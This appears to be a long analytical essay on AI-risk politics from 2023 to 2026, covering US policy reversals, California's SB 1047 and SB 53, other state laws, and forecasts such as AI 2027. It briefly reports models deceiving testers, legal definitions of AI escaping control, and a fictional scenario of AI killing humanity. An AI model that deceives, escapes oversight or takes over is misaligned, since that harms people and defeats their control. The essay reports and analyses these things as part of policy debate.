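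The American record mostly contradicts the objection that talk of extinction distracted officials from AI's present harms. Biden's executive order covered civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and workers, and senators readily discussed elections. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that was largely about AI's present effects. The objection fits the Bletchley summit better, where three of the four discussions of risk concerned misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and only one concerned AI's wider effects on society. The British organisers replied that other international bodies were already working on those effects. It is unclear from these events how much officials would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Researchers have since used experiments to study that question.

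### The fear of crying wolf

Some people who took the danger seriously were uneasy about the success of the warnings. They thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. If so, people in 2028 would see useful products and some ordinary harms, and remember that famous scientists had predicted the end of humanity. Politicians who had supported the warnings would be embarrassed, and the warnings would be ridiculed just as the real danger approached and experts most needed people to listen. Those who were uneasy advised saying plainly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and cooperating with critics who worked on present harms.

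Others in the movement thought this unlikely, because AI would keep producing impressive results and few people would conclude that it had been harmless all along. The sceptics answered that if millions of people enjoyed using AI and no disaster followed, each better model could look like further proof that the warnings were silly.

The political retreat from AI safety began in January 2025, less than two years after the pause letter and before either side could test its prediction.

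### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order from that December, cites the 23 January order and describes the goal as American security and "dominance across many domains".

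In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Dozens of countries, including China, signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain declined.

Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the American change as an apparent shift from safety, such as making AI follow human values, to security, such as protecting it from cyberattacks.

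Neither statement gave a date, so the absence of a catastrophe by January 2025 did not show that the warnings were false. The British changes suggest that the government still took catastrophic risks seriously. The renamed institute was to concentrate on severe dangers, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or free speech.

The change of president explains the American timing much better. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump rescinded it in the same document as dozens of Biden's other orders on many subjects. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress, so this one would have been vulnerable even if every senator had believed in the risk of extinction.

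Competition with China gave the new administration a reason to favour speed, and Vance warned in Paris against partnerships with authoritarian governments. But Biden had also competed with China, restricting its access to advanced chips while asking American companies for safety reports. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump rescinded Biden's AI order. R1 alarmed American investors and may have affected the mood in Paris, but it cannot explain the Republican promise to rescind the order, which was made six months earlier.

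Industry's influence is harder to measure. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024 and complained about Biden's AI policy, so some investors clearly wanted the change. The party's platform matched their wishes, but it is unclear who persuaded whom.

Doubts about the motives of the people who warned of extinction appear to have helped justify the reversal, but there is little sign that a failed prediction caused it. Vance advised governments to ask, whenever a large established company requests safety regulation, whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Reporters had raised the same suspicion on the day of the extinction statement. The signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had helped to persuade Sunak, who thought that developers would not warn about their own technology lightly, but Vance saw a request for rules from such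 companies as a reason for distrust.

The administration's later conduct is also evidence against a general loss of belief in warnings about frontier models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine powerful new models before wider release. The order still includes the phrase "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that some of its tasks resemble those in the order Trump had rescinded. The administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Officials can test whether a model finds weaknesses in software, which they cannot do for the risk of extinction.

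The 2026 review is voluntary, and the order did not define which models the review covers. State legislatures, beginning with California's, passed the laws that require companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks.

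## California's two AI safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed another, SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The argument over SB 1047 was often about whether its supporters had taken their fears from science fiction, while supporters of SB 53 talked mostly about evidence and transparency. But SB 53 also required much less of AI companies, so comparing the two bills is a poor test of whether calmer language helps a warning become law.

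Support in the legislature hardly changed between the two bills, so the difference to explain is in the governor's response. The state Senate's final vote was 30–9 on SB 1047, according to an encyclopaedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and 29–8 on SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### What each bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order, if the computing cost over $100 million. It also covered expensive modifications of such models. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage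 from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

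| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one that meets a standard of reasonable care | Write, follow and publish one, with its standards left largely to the company |
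| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

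SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one for a model that cost $100 million to train, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The state could also have sought damages and court orders. SB 53's maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The bills also define an incident differently. SB 1047 would have required companies to report the theft of a model if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, companies must report a theft only if it results in death or injury. Both bills included protections for employees who report dangers and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers.

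### The charge of science fiction

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that SB 1047 seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She also objected that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the bill relied on official guidance that did not yet exist. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, publicised her letter.

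That month, eight business and free-market groups asked Newsom to veto the bill in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). They called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. But the bill was meant to prevent the first such case, so the lack of past deaths was a weak objection. The groups also cited research that language models cannot learn new skills on their own and therefore pose no existential threat. Even if that were true, a person might still be able to use one to help make a weapon.

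Their objections to the bill's design were better. They thought the law should punish people who misuse AI rather than hold developers responsible for what users do. They also doubted that anyone could calculate an average market price for computing when big customers negotiate their own discounts.

Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quoted the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who said it "almost seems like science fiction" to see an actual bill like this. He wanted a narrower one. Other critics criticized the bill's supporters. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, dismissed a list of them with "EA just doing EA things". EA is effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, part of which is strongly concerned with existential risk. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, noted that some of the industry figures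 calling the worries science fiction had earlier raised safety concerns themselves.

Wiener tried to separate the bill from the wider argument about extinction. In his reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that whatever one thought of "Terminator" risks, they were not the bill's focus. He pointed to new pathogens and attacks on the electricity grid, which national security officials also worried about. He was mostly right about the text, although the clause on crimes committed by a poorly supervised model somewhat resembles the film's scenario. However, a supporter writing on the blog Astral Codex Ten later described the bill as a way to reduce the risk of AI-caused existential catastrophes. Opponents therefore had some basis for connecting the bill to extinction, but its supporters' motives do not change what it requires.

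Wiener also rejected the complaint that catastrophic risks were drawing attention away from present harms. California's legislature considers bills one at a time, and he listed nine others on subjects such as deepfakes, discrimination and election advertising. Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on known AI risks in the month before the veto, so there is little sign that SB 1047 kept the state from addressing them.

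Bengio and Hinton, who had both signed the 2023 extinction statement, were less anxious to sound moderate. They joined the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in writing *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which called SB 1047 the "bare minimum". The bill required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. The four argued that if the dangers really were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument is not quite right, because audits and legal advice cost money whether or not the danger is real.

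They also wrote that vetoing the bill would be a historic mistake, and predicted that this would become more evident within a year, when more capable models appeared. More capable models did appear, but whether the veto was a mistake depends on what the bill would have prevented, which nobody can observe.

Even AI companies were divided over SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic told Newsom the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company still worried about overly broad enforcement.

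### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he explicitly disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve.

Most of his reasons concerned the bill's design. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks, and he worried about the effect on innovation. His complaint about smaller models implies, if anything, that the danger could be wider than the bill assumed, rather than exaggerated. A critic quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* noted that the veto message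 faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

Newsom's remaining objection was about evidence. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of where AI's abilities were heading, and he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". This objection came closest to that of the critics who called the harms theoretical, but he wanted better evidence about future dangers, while they had treated the absence of past disasters as a reason to do nothing.

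Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 helps to show which of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047 mattered. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of whether a hospital or a games company is using them. The legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller models might need another law later. Since Newsom signed the bill anyway, those flaws cannot have been enough for a veto by themselves. The cost to companies and the quality of the evidence are the likelier reasons, and SB 53 improved on SB 1047 in both.

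### The California report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how to regulate advanced AI. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. TIME reported that her new company had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. The reviewers of the draft included Bengio, who had supported the bill.

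*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., June 2025) took no position on any bill, but it rejected the idea that governments should wait for observed harm. It argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. Such a prediction is better supported for nuclear weapons than for AI, because physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions and researchers have nothing comparable for loss of control over AI.

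The historical cases that Bommasani and colleagues cite are closer comparisons. Tobacco companies funded public statements that stressed uncertainty while their own research showed that smoking was harmful. In 1968 a study for the American oil industry's trade association linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In both cases the companies knew more than the public, so anyone waiting for evidence depended on what the companies chose to release. Bommasani and colleagues add that AI companies need not have the same motives.

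The report therefore recommended rules that would produce evidence: published safety practices, whistleblower protections, outside testing and incident reporting. Such rules are useful to people who disagree about the danger, because the evidence could either calm fears or confirm them. The report was uncertain whether warnings about the most extreme risks were right, but said inaction would be extremely harmful if they were.

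They also found that the evidence had changed since the veto. An OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Researchers had observed models deceiving people in tests, although the effects had been harmless so far. Much of this information came from the companies, which is one reason the writers wanted outsiders to check it.

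Wiener based SB 53 on the report. The bill's findings endorse the group's principles by name and repeat its phrase about a "robust and transparent evidence environment". The report had described the evidence for catastrophic risks from advanced AI as "unclear but growing". A July 2025 draft of the bill stated that there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose such risks if developers were careless, but the enacted version says only that "there is concern".

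### Did calmer language make the difference?

Between SB 1047 and SB 53, supporters became more careful about how much anyone knew, but they did not drop the frightening possibilities. SB 53's findings name loss of control among the dangers, whereas SB 1047's findings had mentioned only weapons and cyberattacks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a July 2025 hearing, explained the "technological singularity" to legislators and quoted the extinction statement, while noting that some experts doubted such milestones were near or even attainable.

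The expert report arguably helped SB 53 become law. Newsom had asked for evidence, experts he chose had supplied it, and Wiener put their words into the bill, so a second veto would have been awkward to explain. The group's leaders also included an opponent of SB 1047, which made it harder to dismiss the report as the work of doomsayers.

But the new language did not win over the bill's organised opponents. In July 2025, when SB 53 already contained the report's principles, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed as opponents the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had both signed the 2024 letter asking for a veto. Legislators then weakened the bill. To satisfy opponents, according to the committee's September analysis, they dropped independent audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million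 and removed the attorney general's power to change which companies the law covers. The report had recommended outside assessment of risks. The legislature kept the report's language about verification but dropped the audits, which were the strongest means of verification in the bill.

Models had also become more capable since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The Trump administration had renamed and redirected the federal AI Safety Institute, whose work Newsom had pointed to in his veto message. The leading companies were publishing safety plans voluntarily, so a law requiring the plans added little to their work.

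The clearest test of whether language or content mattered more would be a bill with SB 1047's duties and SB 53's findings, or the reverse. Researchers could approximate this by randomly giving legislative staff versions of a bill that differ only in their justification or only in their duties, although staff have less to lose in an experiment than a governor does. Records of the advice Newsom received in both years would be better evidence about his own decisions. The cuts made after July 2025 suggest that industry groups cared mainly about content, but the language may still have mattered to Newsom.

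### Mild rules and dire warnings

If SB 53 succeeded partly because it required little, that raises a different credibility problem. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay warning of superintelligent systems out of control, bioterrorism and the collapse of the economic order. He expected "powerful AI" within one or two years. To address loss of control, he proposed starting with transparency laws such as SB 53.

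Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* that Amodei's proposals "read like they were written for a different world". ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and SB 53 became law in September 2025, so even a mild law had taken almost three years. If powerful AI was one or two years away, there would be no time to collect evidence, persuade Congress and then pass stricter rules. Hashim concluded that by asking for so little, Amodei made it easy to dismiss him as another executive "crying wolf to shape regulation in his favor".

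SB 53's timetable supports this criticism. Companies already have to publish their safety plans, but the state's first annual summary of reported incidents is not due until 2027, when, by Amodei's estimate, powerful AI might already exist. If the reports are alarming, the law does not impose stricter duties, so legislators would have to pass a new bill.

According to Hashim, Amodei replies that evidence has to come first. Lawmakers who write detailed rules for a technology they don't understand may produce "safety theater", procedures that look protective but achieve nothing, and bad laws are hard to repeal. The California report gives this position some support, since legislators who cannot see companies' test results are poorly placed to decide which tests to require. There is also a political reason, which is that the governor had already vetoed a stricter California bill.

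Transformer is right that Amodei moves between two different defences of mild rules. The view that they are wise for now is a claim about how much anyone knows, while the view that they are all a legislature will pass is a claim about politics. Someone who holds the second view can still say openly that the danger calls for more. Bengio and his co-signatories did that when they supported SB 1047 while calling it the bare minimum. A listener could disagree with them about the danger, but would have less reason to doubt that they believed their own warning.

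A modest proposal is also weak evidence of insincerity, because people who fear a disaster may reasonably accept whatever protection they can get. The suspicion is stronger for the head of an AI company, since stricter rules would restrict his own business. Hashim adds that Anthropic had helped water down bills in the past.

### New York and Illinois

In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York was already considering its own bill, the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in 2025 required independent audits and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. As in California, the final law is milder. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York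 RAISE Act* (November 2026). These developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million.

Illinois passed an audit requirement, which California had twice failed to enact. Its law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Its passage shows that such a requirement was politically possible, although Illinois lawmakers had also seen another year of progress in AI. The audits will begin in 2028, two years after the first ones would have been due under SB 1047.

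## Forecasts of imminent superintelligence and their record

When Hashim suggested that Amodei sounded like an executive "crying wolf", he was repeating an old complaint. Critics of AI warnings often say that earlier warnings did not come true, and their usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not release in full until that November.

### GPT-2 and the words "too dangerous"

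In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

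Headlines that week called the model "too dangerous" to make public, and the description persisted. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, AbuAssar attributes the quotation "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI, but the sentences he quotes from the announcement mention only malicious applications. OpenAI published larger versions in stages over the following nine months and reported no strong evidence of misuse. If this was a false alarm, it was a hedged warning about spam and propaganda, not a prediction of catastrophe. Critics have a stronger case against the publicity, because withholding a product makes it sound powerful whatever the motive.

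People also mistake proposals for predictions. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed strict audits and security rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations. Meta had already let anyone download a model above that threshold. The threshold looks much too low in hindsight, but a proposal to check models of a certain size does not imply that every such model will cause a disaster.

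In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton has admitted his mistake. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job*, used the episode in September 2026 to argue against AI "doomerism". The failed prediction is fair evidence that an expert on neural networks can misjudge a labour market, but weaker evidence about Hinton's warnings of extinction, which do not depend on how hospitals hire.

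### Two routes to 2027

Two widely read forecasts led people to associate superintelligence with 2027. The first was *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the software. He estimated that each was growing about threefold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a model four years after GPT-4 would have about 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute.

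Aschenbrenner expected growth in effective compute to produce a jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to the difference between a preschooler and a clever secondary-school pupil. He also expected developers to turn chatbots into agents that could work on a task for weeks. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Large numbers of these models might then make a decade of software progress in a year or less. He based his growth rates on data, but nobody had measured how much effective compute a model needs to do a researcher's job. He relied instead on the comparison with schoolchildren, which is the weakest step in the argument.

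Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, led the second project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company whose AI becomes good enough at programming to set off an intelligence explosion, which leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the company slows down in time. In the other, it keeps racing and the AI kills humanity in 2030. The team wrote the story period by period, threw the draft away and started again, drawing on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong forecasting record, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had found no good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

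The dates came partly from two versions of a statistical model the team built. One extended the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The other extended scores on a test of AI research tasks, then added time for the difference between passing a test and doing a job. The two versions gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed that the models might be wrong.

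Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the United States might pause if AI became too dangerous, and Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. Vance's interest in the paper is an example of attention, the earliest stage of policy uptake, and it did not lead to a pause. Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, recommended *Situational Awareness* on social media in September 2024, but she held no office.

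### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. The year was in fact the authors' mode, the single most likely year. A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it can be much later. Suppose she gives AGI these chances, which are invented:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
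|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2040, spread evenly | 27% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. She thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will *not* arrive in 2027. If that year passes without it and she learns nothing else, she drops the first row and scales up the others to add up to 100%, which moves her median to 2033. A journalist could report that she had delayed her prediction by three years, or by six if he mistook 2027 for her old median, although nothing had happened that she thought unlikely.

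Real forecasts are lopsided in the same way, because AGI could arrive much later than expected but only a little sooner. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland gave a 10% chance that this would happen by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

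When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* admitted that the team had kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change". It suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would move more slowly four times out of five. An early review, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, said that almost nobody connected with the project expected events to move that fast. The authors share the blame for the confusion about their forecasts, because they explained the title, which everyone would see, in a footnote that few people would read. They added a prominent correction in November 2025.

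### August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate, but many users found it only somewhat better than earlier models. Within days, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the "doomer" forecasts had been wrong. He said they had expected one model to improve itself and leave its rivals behind, whereas the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

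Sacks had described the market accurately, but GPT-5 was a poor test of the forecasts. In *AI 2027*, the AI agents of mid-2025 are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and people joke about them online. More specialised agents are starting to change the work of programmers and researchers, but the large speed-up of AI research comes later, so a disappointing model that summer did not contradict the scenario. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. The equivalent task length for OpenAI's best model that April had been an hour and a half, so progress was roughly following the earlier trend.

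The forecasters also moved their dates back. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2029 that August, and to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. In November Kokotajlo said events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Sacks and Krishnan could reasonably have said that the evidence favoured later dates, but a delay of two to four years does not disprove the forecasts.

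Newspapers then made the mistake shown in the invented example. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that this and similar articles compared the team's old mode with its new medians, and implied that the team had once been confident about 2027. The complaint was fair, although the medians had also moved.

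### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI as a tool and that its effects on society will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

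Most of the evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" concerns adoption, which the paper separates from the invention of better AI methods and the development of products. Hospitals and courts are slow to trust complex software, for good reason. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had let it use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which happens after diagnosis. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

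Narayanan and Kapoor make more limited claims about capability than critics of AI warnings sometimes suggest. They accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, and say their argument would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit. But they doubt that test scores reveal much about useful ability. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memory, and lawyers spend much of their time on work that no exam measures. They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent.

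The argument about adoption is good, but it applies least to AI research. A company that builds a better AI researcher can use it immediately, without waiting for a hospital to approve it or a factory to move its machines. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection and argue that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, not development. This is plausible for discrimination and job losses, but less convincing for a model that can break into computer systems, because a single thief or careless developer could do harm with it before ordinary businesses adopt it.

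### The dates move forward again

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed direction in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved their median forecasts for AGI about a year and a half earlier. Progress in programming had been faster than they expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of task AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the task length AI would need to manage to replace programmers, from three years of human work to one.

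The date is sensitive to such judgements. If an AI can now do one-hour tasks and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching tasks that take three years (6,000 hours) requires about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one-year tasks requires 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. These two modest changes bring the date forward by more than two years. The team's full model is more complicated, but it depends on similar guesses.

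The largest revision came in November. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks, and reported on 5 November that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past (possibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by then below 4%. They all now thought that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

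Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's report, saying it would help competitors. METR also depends on the company's permission for such work. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. The blog post *Quickly, There’s No Time* put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. It warned that some people were overreacting and asked why anyone had needed METR's visit to believe what the companies were already saying.

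Other data suggest a slower pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a sceptical essay from the same month, used figures OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete at work with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. The essay argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messy. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about exams with evidence from inside the companies. It does not directly contradict METR's finding at Anthropic, which concerned well-specified tasks.

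### Todd's scoring

Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, went back over 18 months of predictions in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own forecasts and other people's with the results:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
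| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
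| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts of the two test scores were higher than most people's but still far too low. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

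Todd chose the questions and marked his own work, and several questions concern the kind of test that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Results on open mathematical problems are harder to dismiss, because no model could have memorised the answers. Revenue is evidence of adoption, but Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account would predict. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

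The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved in 88 hours a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward.

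The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI can prove things but has hardly shown that it can ask profound questions. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand something, while AI companies mostly want methods that work. He argued that a tireless system can find such methods by trying ideas from neighbouring fields. His reply is strongest where an automated test of an idea takes little compute, and weaker where the test needs a very large training run. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel granted that today's models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, which makes them less productive at ordinary work.

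Patel and the *AI 2027* team both relied heavily on METR's report, so their forecasts do not independently confirm each other. The AI researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo, Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Erdil's median forecast for the automation of all work is 2040. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any game on the video-game shop Steam and guide a robot through folding laundry at roughly human speed, so people will soon be able to check part of his forecast too. He and Kokotajlo agreed that governments needed a plan even if the chance was only 20%.

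### Who was wrong, and about what

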